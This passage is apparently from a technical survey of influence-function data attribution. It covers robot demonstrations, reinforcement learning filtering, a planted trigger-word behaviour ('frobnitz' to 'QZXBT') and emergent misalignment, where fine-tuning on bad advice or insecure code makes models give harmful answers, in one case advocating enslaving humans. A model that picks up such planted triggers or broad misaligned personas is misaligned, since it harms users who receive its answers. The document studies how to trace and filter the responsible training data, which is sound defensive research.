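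Most studies that attribute judged outcomes have not compared them with plain log-probabilities. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace the results of reinforcement learning to recent training records. They chose a score-function target with a baseline because raw rewards gave noisy scores. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, they dropped the records with negative scores, about half of the data, and the model surpassed standard training in less than half as many rounds. They also tried a different way of assigning rewards to tokens, but both versions weight log-probabilities by judged outcomes. Paulo and colleagues compare attribution methods and training sets, but not measurement functions.

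None of these studies attributes both the behavior rate and the mean log-probability of fixed completions, using the same model, prompts and attribution method, and then retrains to see which scores better predict the rate. Most of the extra compute for such a test would go to retraining, because EK-FAC can score the training data against several mean query gradients in one pass. A developer could compute one gradient from a pool of on-policy completions, one from an equal number of completions per prompt and one from borrowed text, then remove the top-scoring examples for each and retrain with several random seeds. The four-prompt example suggests including prompts with very different rates, since the measures weight prompts with similar rates almost equally.

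## CUPID: attributing a policy's success rate from sampled runs

CUPID traces a robot's success rate to its training data, which consists of demonstrations in which people guide the robot through a task. The robot's policy, the model that chooses its actions, learns to imitate these demonstrations. The training loss measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrated actions, but users care about whether the robot completes the task. A policy with a low loss can still fail, because one mistake may put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers.

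*Quality over Quantity* (2026) attributes the loss on held-out demonstrations. This needs no test runs but has the same weakness. Agia and colleagues instead attribute the outcomes of runs sampled from the policy.

### From outcomes to single actions

Each run τ has a return R(τ) of 1 for a success or −1 for a failure, so the expected return J is 2p − 1, where p is the success rate. The "performance influence" of a demonstration is its influence score with J as the measurement function:

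performance influence = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g is the demonstration's training gradient, averaged over its steps.

J depends on the physics of the robot and its surroundings, which the developer usually cannot differentiate. Fortunately, she doesn't have to. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the physical world's probability for each resulting state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters. The score-function estimator then gives

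∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The actions in a run play the same role as the tokens in a completion.

Proposition 1 in the CUPID paper puts this gradient into the formula for performance influence. For a demonstration ξ with T steps,

performance influence of ξ = E[(R(τ)/T) Σ(actions in τ) Σ(actions in ξ) I],

where I is the influence score of one demonstrated action on the log-probability of one action in the run. By itself, I only helps to explain why the robot acted as it did. The return adds whether the run ended well. The factor 1/T comes from averaging the training loss over the demonstration's steps. CUPID does not divide by the length of the run, so it avoids the length normalization that would distort a rate.

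For m sampled runs, the whole calculation reduces to one return-weighted mean gradient,

q̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ R(τᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

and each demonstration's score is −q̄ᵀH⁻¹g. The published algorithm takes a longer route. It scores every pair of a run's action and a demonstrated action, then adds up the scores. With 100 runs and 200 demonstrations of 300 steps each, that makes 1.8 billion scores.

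The longer route wastes little time despite this number, because CUPID uses TRAK to compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers. The dot products would take about 14 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Agia and colleagues estimate that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. Averaging would hardly reduce that, since the developer still has to compute the gradients. The two routes give the same performance influence as long as she leaves out TRAK's soft threshold.

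The separate scores are useful only for a variant called CUPID-Quality, which also penalizes demonstrations with outlying scores. It finds these demonstrations by taking maximums and minimums over pairs of actions, which can't be computed from a mean gradient.

### Success rates after retraining

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, each with 300 demonstrations of mixed quality. They sampled 100 runs per task, used the scores to remove or add demonstrations, and retrained with three random seeds. The benefit depended on the task. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On Square, a harder task, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. Careful selection helped most on Transport, which requires two coordinated arms and where CUPID-Quality beat a standard policy while using less than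 a third of the demonstrations and a tenth of the parameters.

DemInf, another selection method, kept demonstrations with better quality labels than CUPID did, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded at least as often. The demonstrations with the best labels were therefore not always the most useful for training.

On a real robot arm, the researchers used only 25 runs to compute the scores and another 25 to test each new policy. The table gives the success rates. "Known labels" means the researchers chose the demonstrations using information hidden from the other methods.

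| Task and change to the data | Before | Random choice | CUPID | CUPID-Quality | Known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie a knot: remove 66% | 36% | 32% | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Tie a knot: add 33% of new data | 32% | 44% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| Tuck a box under a shelf: remove 66% | 0% | 44% | 84% | 4% | 88% |
| Tuck a box under a shelf: add 33% of new data | 0% | 40% | 88% | 16% | 92% |
| Pull out a book: remove 50% | 44% | 48% | 84% | 20% | 96% |

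The box task had 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up first. Changing how the weight was distributed inside the box then made sliding unreliable. In the book task, most demonstrations with a white background used a horizontal pull, and the robot learned to use that pull even when a second book lay on top. CUPID reduced both problems, but CUPID-Quality favored the bad strategy in both tasks because that strategy looked smoother and more consistent.

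With 25 test runs, the standard error of a success rate can reach 10 percentage points, so the difference between 72% and 80% means little. Removing random demonstrations also raised success on the box task from 0% to 44%. Results on that task evidently depend heavily on which demonstrations remain, so a single retrained policy is limited evidence.

In simulation, the quality of the selected data stopped changing after only about 25 to 50 runs for the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 for Transport. A developer who just wants to separate helpful from harmful demonstrations doesn't need precise scores.

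The selected data also improved π0, a large general-purpose robot model, although the scores came from much smaller policies. *ATHENA* (2026) computes scores for π0 itself, using the same weights of 1 and −1.

### A stand-in for the log-probability

These experiments used diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same action, so its log-probability is hard to compute. The usual substitute is the negative of the training loss, which measures how well the network predicts the noise that training adds to a demonstrated action. When Agia and colleagues tried this, the demonstrated actions with the highest scores rarely resembled the robot's own actions.

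CUPID instead uses the squared length of the predicted noise, averaged over 64 random draws. This quantity does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, but in earlier research on image generators it predicted the effects of removing training data better than the loss did. CUPID computes the gradient of this quantity for both the runs and the demonstrations, so a demonstration scores high if its gradients resemble those of successful runs, after a correction for curvature.

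Proposition 1 does not cover this substitute. Adding a constant to every return leaves the expected result unchanged with true log-probabilities, but not with the substitute. Whatever successful and failed runs have in common gets a total weight of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the success rate. In the book task, p is 44% and the weight is only −0.12, so the common part nearly cancels. If p were 90%, the weight would be 0.8, and demonstrations of typical behavior could score high even if they had nothing to do with success.

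The box task is the opposite extreme, since all the runs failed and every return was −1. With true log-probabilities, the expected mean gradient over failed runs is −∇p/(1 − p), which is close to zero when success is very rare, so the estimate from 25 failures would be almost pure noise. CUPID probably worked here because the stand-in gave low scores to the sliding demonstrations, which resembled the failed runs. This is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't estimate the success rate's gradient. Subtracting the average return from each run's return would remove the common part in the other tasks, but it would leave no signal in this one.

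### Keeping a score for each run

A mean gradient also doesn't show which runs a demonstration affects. Suppose that, out of four successful runs, demonstrations a and b each raise the log-probability of the first two by 1, and demonstration c does the same for the last two. Each demonstration has a mean effect of 0.5, but a developer who can add only two should probably choose a and c, or b and c, so that all four runs become more likely.

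*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore keeps each demonstration's influence on every run. It splits these scores into the return-weighted total that CUPID uses and a remainder, then chooses demonstrations with high totals and different remainders. A developer can do this with one query gradient per run, still far fewer than one per action.

In three real-world tasks, Zhu and colleagues combined a fixed set of real demonstrations with simulated ones. Policies trained on the simulated demonstrations they selected had success rates 35 to 80 percentage points higher than policies trained on the full simulated pool. For these tasks, they scored the demonstrations using only successful runs. That would still give the direction of the success rate's gradient if they had used gradients of the true log-probabilities, but they substituted loss gradients.

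### Returns in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. PPO, a common algorithm, samples a batch of runs and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. It then updates the model to make actions with positive advantages more likely, samples a new batch from the updated model, and repeats the process. Changing one record therefore changes the later data too, so an influence function has no fixed dataset to reweight.

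Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing only within a round. Their measurement function is the average of

Â(s, a) log π(a | s)

over the records in the batch, where Â is the estimated advantage. It takes the place of CUPID's 1 or −1 and gives each action its own weight. The score is the dot product of this function's gradient with the gradient of PPO's objective on one record, without a curvature matrix. PPO maximizes this objective, so a positive score means the record helps.

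At the start of a round, PPO's policy objective for a record has the gradient Â∇ log π. The mean query gradient therefore equals the batch's average training gradient, apart from PPO's other loss terms, and the method removes records whose gradients oppose that average. This can work even with noisy advantages, because errors in individual records partly cancel when averaged. In one simple game, many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages with the wrong sign, according to estimates from extra simulated runs. But the method cannot correct an error that most of the batch shares.

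Across six games and control tasks, training with filtering matched standard PPO's best performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Removing random records instead made training worse. In the experiment on reducing a language model's toxicity, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter.

A record that looks harmful within its round can still help later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in a simulated moon-landing game. Its estimator follows a record's effect through later updates, as MAGIC does, and adds a term for the change in the data the policy collects. In two-round tests on two simulated walking robots, its scores had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later updates. Leaving out the data-collection term made almost no difference. Averaging over runs remains exact,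 but correlations near 0.2 leave most of the effect unpredicted.

### Reference answers as the target

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses a different target for training language models to reason. Its method, I-PPO, computes the gradient of the average loss on a validation set of questions with human-preferred solutions. It then scores each sampled answer by the dot product of this gradient with the answer's training gradient. As in LESS, a positive score means training on the answer should make the human-preferred solutions more likely. I-PPO discards answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

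Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share of correct sampled answers rose from 40.3% with PPO to 46.1% with I-PPO for Rho-1B, and from 55.7% to 68.3% for Llama-3-8B. I-PPO did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. The significance tests seem to rely on five evaluations of each trained model, so they would not account for randomness in training.

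Discarding a random half of the answers did worse, so smaller batches alone do not explain the gain. But I-PPO uses reference solutions during reinforcement learning, which ordinary PPO does not, and this extra guidance could explain some of the gain.

The measurement function here is the mean log-probability of borrowed text, not the rate of correct answers, so a correct answer that uses an unusual method could get a negative score. The filter still seemed to catch some bad reasoning. Among answers with the right result, another language model found flawed or missing steps more often in those with negative scores.

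### A planted behavior with a known cause

Better performance after filtering does not prove that a method can find the cause of a particular behavior. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests that ability directly with an open-source toolkit called BehaviorTrace. In the test, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples started the habit, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO followed. During the first 200 of those steps, about half of the sampled answers could earn a large bonus for containing QZXBT.

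The answers that earned this bonus are the known cause. In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

Nautiyal then ranked all the training answers with several attribution methods and counted how many of the top-ranked ones had earned the bonus. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked all the answers by gradient size alone, with no target.

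| Share of top-ranked answers that earned the bonus | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with a target | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Gradient size alone beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from them when they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, which made the gradients larger in the steps where it applied. This part of the test also used one gradient for all the answers in a training step, so no method could distinguish between those answers. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps, in which the model was learning, every method did about as well as chance.

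A further test used a separate gradient for each newly sampled answer and measured how often a method ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it, after adjusting for fluency. A method that compared gradient directions got this right 49%, 62% and 63% of the time on the three seeds, where 50% is chance. Sampling new answers from the second model lowered its result from 62% to 53%. A developer who tested only one model with one set of samples could have concluded either that the method works or that it does no better than chance.

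In all three seeds, however, QZXBT gave a useless target when it was placed in the wrong context. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens in real responses with two possible targets. A target built from those tokens where they occurred in the model's responses had cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. A target built by placing QZXBT at the start of an artificial reply had cosines of −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

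This does not show that the better target can find the responsible training data, because the study compared it only with the gradients of other real responses. Producing a single made-up word is also an unusual behavior. Borrowed text worked well enough for IF-Guide to reduce toxicity, which can take many forms.

### Choosing the completions to average

The safest choice is still to average the gradients of on-policy completions in which the behavior arises naturally. If a developer has only a few, she can insert the behavior into the model's other responses where it would normally occur, instead of writing bare examples. She can then check whether the mean gradient of the edited responses points in roughly the same direction as that of the real ones. This check takes little computation and could reveal a bad target before she scores any training data.

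She also has to decide which tokens to include. The QZXBT tokens make up a small part of a long response, so the gradient from the rest of the text can obscure theirs. If a response counts as showing the behavior as soon as a certain word appears, she can drop the tokens after that word, because their gradients have an expected value of zero in on-policy samples and add only noise. She should keep the earlier tokens, because they affect whether the model gets to the word. Using only the word's own tokens would give a clearer signal, but it would measure only how likely the model is to write the word once it has reached that point.

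She should also compare her results with a ranking by gradient size. Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with several other ways of choosing demonstrations, but not with gradient size, so it is unclear how much of CUPID's advantage comes from the returns. Finally, she should repeat the attribution with newly sampled completions and, if possible, a second trained model.

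## Two studies of emergent misalignment: judge-weighted gradients and averages of the most extreme answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong career advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It is harder to trace than the planted behavior in BehaviorTrace, which was a single made-up word, because it can appear in a model's answer to almost any question. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to a 2025 experiment in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans. According to Reddy and colleagues, fine-tuning on secure code does not have this effect, and neither does fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material.

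A leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that models learn harmful personas during pretraining and that training on narrow bad data strengthens them. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single internal feature of a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. The behavior to attribute is therefore the rate of misaligned answers across varied questions, and those answers may share few words with the training data that caused them.

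Two 2026 studies, with two researchers in common, used mean query gradients to trace emergent misalignment to training data. One weights the gradient of every sampled answer by a judge's score, while the other averages the gradients of only the few worst answers.

### Weighting 440 answers by a judge's scores

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, cars or education. They then asked it 44 questions, 10 times each, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it aligned with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. It rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned, but rated about 45% as misaligned after the model was trained on the career advice.

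To build the mean query gradient, the researchers centered the scores within each question and used them to weight the gradients of the answers:

q̄ = (1/440) Σₓ Σᵢ (s̄ₓ − sₓᵢ) ∇ log π(yₓᵢ | x).

Here sₓᵢ is the score of answer i to question x, and s̄ₓ is the mean score of that question's 10 answers. Good answers get high scores, so subtracting each score from the mean gives bad answers positive weights. A positive influence score then means that a training example increases misalignment.

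The 10 weights for each question add up to zero, so anything its 10 answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, cancels exactly. IF-Guide also removed shared features by subtraction, but its toxic and non-toxic completions came from different prompts. Here the answers being compared always respond to the same question, so the question's topic cancels too.

The table shows the weights for two questions, each with four made-up scores. The last column shows what the weights would be if each answer were scored only as misaligned (1) or not (0).

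| Question | Judge's score | Weight from centered scores | Weight from centered 1s and 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning oil | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Burning oil | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Burning oil | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Burning oil | 5 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Write a poem | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Write a poem | 9 (three answers) | −1.5 each | 0 |

With centered scores, one poem gets the largest weight because it is much worse than the other poems, although it does not count as misaligned. The gradient therefore describes the mean score, while the main results report the misalignment rate. The mismatch probably made little difference, since Paulo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they measured the mean score.

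### Whether the scores are also divided by their spread

The researchers probably did not divide the centered scores by their standard deviation, although the study describes its loss as similar to GRPO, which does. The study mentions only the centering, and the researchers computed their gradients with Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues report uses the Dr. GRPO loss. This variant of GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the divisions by the standard deviation and by answer length.

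Dividing by the standard deviation would have made tiny differences in the judge's scores for good answers count as much as the difference between safe and dangerous advice. Suppose half of the answers to one question score 8.9 and the rest 9.0, while another question's answers are split evenly between 1 and 9. Centering alone gives the second question's answers weights 80 times as large. Dividing as well would make the weights equal in size.

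Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for outcomes of 0 and 1. If k of a question's n answers show the behavior, centering gives the question a gradient of

[k(n − k)/n²] × (mean gradient of those k answers − mean gradient of the rest).

Dividing by the standard deviation replaces the factor in square brackets with its square root. A question with one bad answer out of 10 has 36% of the weight of an evenly split question after centering alone, and 60% after also dividing by the standard deviation.

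The division would also make the weights depend on the number of samples, which centering alone does not do. For a behavior that appears in 5% of answers, sampling eight answers gives a question 54% of the weight it would have with unlimited samples. With or without the division, a question contributes nothing if all its answers get the same score, even if they are all harmful.

### Cosines, projections and adapters

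For most of their scores, Paulo and colleagues used the cosine between q̄ and each training gradient at the end of training, without an inverse Hessian. As with a single LESS subtask at one checkpoint, the cosine ranks examples differently from the dot product only because it ignores the length of each training gradient. In BehaviorTrace, gradient size alone did as well as the targeted methods, but it cannot directly explain results based on the cosine.

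They first compressed each module's gradient to 256 numbers with a random projection. This adds a random error of roughly 1/√256, or 0.06, to the cosine between two unrelated vectors. The error for the whole model should be smaller because the errors of its many modules partly cancel, but sampling more answers would not reduce it.

The researchers computed gradients only for the LoRA adapters. This is a fairly small departure from the plain formula, because fine-tuning changed no other weights. But it limits the attribution to fine-tuning data, even if the harmful personas come from pretraining.

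They also computed scores with EK-FAC, which worked slightly better than cosines on all three datasets. For the other ten models, they used only cosines, which take much less time.

### Removing a fifth of the data

To test the scores, Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the examples and retrained 12 models, one for each combination of four initializations and three data orderings. They compared removal by influence score with random removal and with removal by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labels all the bad advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its log-probabilities instead of its labels. The table gives the results for career advice.

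| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

If each of the 12 models gives 440 answers, sampling noise in their average rate is about 0.7 percentage points. Differences between training runs add more noise, but the gap of almost 15 points between removing the highest-scoring examples and removing the lowest-scoring ones is probably too large to be due to chance. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results. Ranking examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing.

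Removing bad advice can make a model worse because influence scores are relative to the rest of the training set. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, so the scores −q̄ᵀH⁻¹g do too. Some examples must therefore have negative scores, even if every example is harmful compared with no fine-tuning. For the same reason, removing a random fifth of the examples should have almost no effect. The argument is only approximate here, because one epoch of training stops short of a minimum and cosines rescale the gradients.

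The choice of examples made a larger difference when training used only 5% of the data (about 300 examples), with misalignment rates ranging from 20% to 60%. A random 5% gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset. This result helps explain why removing the top fifth lowered the rate by only 5 points, since the remaining four-fifths were more than enough to teach the behavior.

The researchers also sorted the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. The top group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points compared with random data, and the bottom group lowered it by about 20. Between these two groups, the rate mostly fell as the scores fell, so the scores are informative across the whole range.

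Some of this effect comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. After training on the lowest-scoring 20%, the model gave bad advice on the original subject just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%. The examples fit this explanation. One of the highest-scoring answers tells a paralegal who wants to work in tech to get a certificate in typewriting, while one of the lowest-scoring only recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But when Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities, selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

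### How many questions the gradient needs

The study used the same 44 questions to compute the scores and to test the retrained models, which could make the scores look better than they are. To check this, the researchers computed q̄ from 22, 36 or all 44 questions and tested on all 44 each time. The results were very similar for all three set sizes.

That test still includes the 22 query questions. A stricter test computed scores from one category of questions, such as safety emergencies, and evaluated them on another, such as the model's opinions about humans. The scores still predicted misalignment, though slightly less well than when the categories matched. This suggests that the gradients for different questions share a direction, as expected if fine-tuning strengthens a general persona. If each question had depended on different training data, halving the set of questions would have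 made the scores less predictive.

The choice of model mattered more. For career and education advice, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. In IF-Guide, a proxy model's scores worked almost as well as the model's own, perhaps because much of the method's effect comes from the penalty on selected tokens.

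### Finding bad examples and ranking their effects

Paulo and colleagues also trained on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a random bad example ranks above a random good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917, yet removing the 20% of examples it ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%. Removing a fifth of this mix leaves three-fifths of the bad advice even if every removed example is bad, so the effect also depends on which bad examples are removed.

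Rosser and Lee got a much worse result for EK-FAC in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, then removed half of the mix and retrained.

| Method for choosing the half to remove | Bad examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
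| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

They tested each model on 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling noise. Removing half of the data favors an accurate classifier, because the classifier can remove nearly all the bad examples. This explains why the judge succeeded, but not why the third method halved the misalignment rate despite removing fewer bad examples than EK-FAC. EK-FAC must have missed many of the bad examples that contributed most to misalignment.

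Rosser and Lee also tried to filter out seven broader habits that a model showed after general fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of the data worked no better than random removal, with every ranking method. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the habits, so they suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. If so, the habits don't come from any small part of the fine-tuning data, and even perfect influence scores would not help a developer remove them by filtering.

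### Averaging the most extreme answers

Kowal and colleagues studied two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and math problems with mistakes. Each dataset was half benign. A judge scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers ranked the answers by this score. For the standard influence function, they averaged the gradients of the top K answers and used EK-FAC for the curvature:

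q̄ = (1/K) Σ(top K answers) ∇ log π(y | x).

The main results use K = 5. The paper reports little difference between using one answer and five, although it argues that attribution from a single example depends too much on wording. This is a weak test of averaging, because five answers reduce independent noise by a factor of at most 2.2, and the most extreme answers may resemble one another. All the weights are positive, so features that the five answers share stay in the mean.

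Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting where fine-tuning had produced it. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% often produced a more "evil" model than training on all the data. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the model's score rose from about 1% with the full dataset to about 10% with the selected examples. Half of the full dataset was benign, so removing benign examples alone would produce some of that increase.

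### An internal direction as the measurement function

The study's main proposal, Concept Influence, keeps the influence function but changes the measurement. Let a(x, θ) be the model's activations at one layer as it processes a text x, and let v be a direction in those activations that represents a trait. The measurement function is

f(θ) = vᵀa(x, θ),

which is how strongly the activations point in the direction v. For v, the researchers used persona vectors, which earlier work had shown to control traits such as evil. The influence score is still −∇fᵀH⁻¹g, though the paper omits the minus sign.

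This average measures how strongly one layer represents the trait when the model reads answers already chosen, not how often the model writes harmful answers. It also leaves out the parameters of every later layer, because they cannot affect the measured layer's activations. For Qwen, the researchers measured layer 20 of 28, so Concept Influence would not detect it if fine-tuning made the later layers more likely to turn the same activations into a harmful answer.

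The advantage is that a direction can leave out much of an answer's incidental wording. One of the model's answers gave violent advice about revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. For this answer, the standard influence function favored groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence favored groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

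Concept Influence also outperformed the standard influence function in the retraining tests, on all four datasets for evil in Qwen and again for sycophancy. The two methods' scores correlated at only about 0.4 on most datasets, although both methods used EK-FAC and answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. Changing the measurement function can therefore reorder the training data considerably.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two methods that need no parameter gradients. Without the curvature matrix, the score for a training example z is

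−vᵀJ(x)J(z)ᵀ∇ₐL(z),

where J holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z), which no longer depends on the query text. The Projection Difference method then substitutes another quantity for −∇ₐL(z): the activations on the training answer minus those on the answer the model would have given itself. Vector Filter drops the model's own answer and scores each example by vᵀa alone.

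The paper calls these first-order approximations, but nothing guarantees that J(x)J(z)ᵀ is close to the identity, so the retraining results are a better reason to trust them. The table lists how long each method took to score 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

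The first two times exclude fitting the curvature. They are nearly equal because both methods spend most of their time on the same training gradients.

The two faster methods did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. They were less reliable for math mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. On OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations, Vector Filter gave the best result. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest matched the instruction-following score of a model trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

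### A contrast across all answers or the likelihood of a few

The mean gradient of Paulo and colleagues estimates how the average judge score over all 44 questions would change. The average of the top K answers is closer to the gradient of a rare event's rate, because it includes only answers above some trait score. With five answers out of 440, the most extreme 1%, this average would give high scores to data that make a model's worst answers more frequent. Data that turn many good answers into mildly bad ones could score much lower.

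In the example with two questions, the two worst answers would both be about burning oil. Their mean gradient would include whatever makes the model write about kitchen fires and would contain nothing about the poem.

Each choice suits the behavior rate in its study. At a rate of 45%, the developer has plenty of good and bad answers to contrast. When a model trained on insecure code has an evil score of only 1%, the developer may have only a few extreme answers, though sampling more would make the average less noisy.

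Averaging over bad answers alone, without any good answers, can still work if the training examples are closely matched. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by their mean gradient similarity to a model's misaligned answers. The insecure examples tended to score higher, with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Features shared by both kinds of code raise both sets of scores, so they don't affect this comparison much. Such features could matter a lot in a dataset that mixes chats and code, because those examples differ in much more than safety.

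The retraining results do not show which average is better. Paulo and colleagues mainly removed examples from data that was entirely bad, while Kowal and colleagues started with data that was half benign, which gave their methods an easier distinction to find. The studies also used different models, questions and judges, and one reports the share of misaligned answers while the other reports a trait score. Vetter and colleagues use another measure, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent. The length of the test questions also matters, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of two Qwen models.

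A direct comparison would use one fine-tuned model and one set of sampled answers. The developer could compute one mean gradient from the centered scores, another from the five worst answers and a third from the activations along v. She would then have to retrain 48 models, 12 for each of the three resulting rankings and 12 for random removal.
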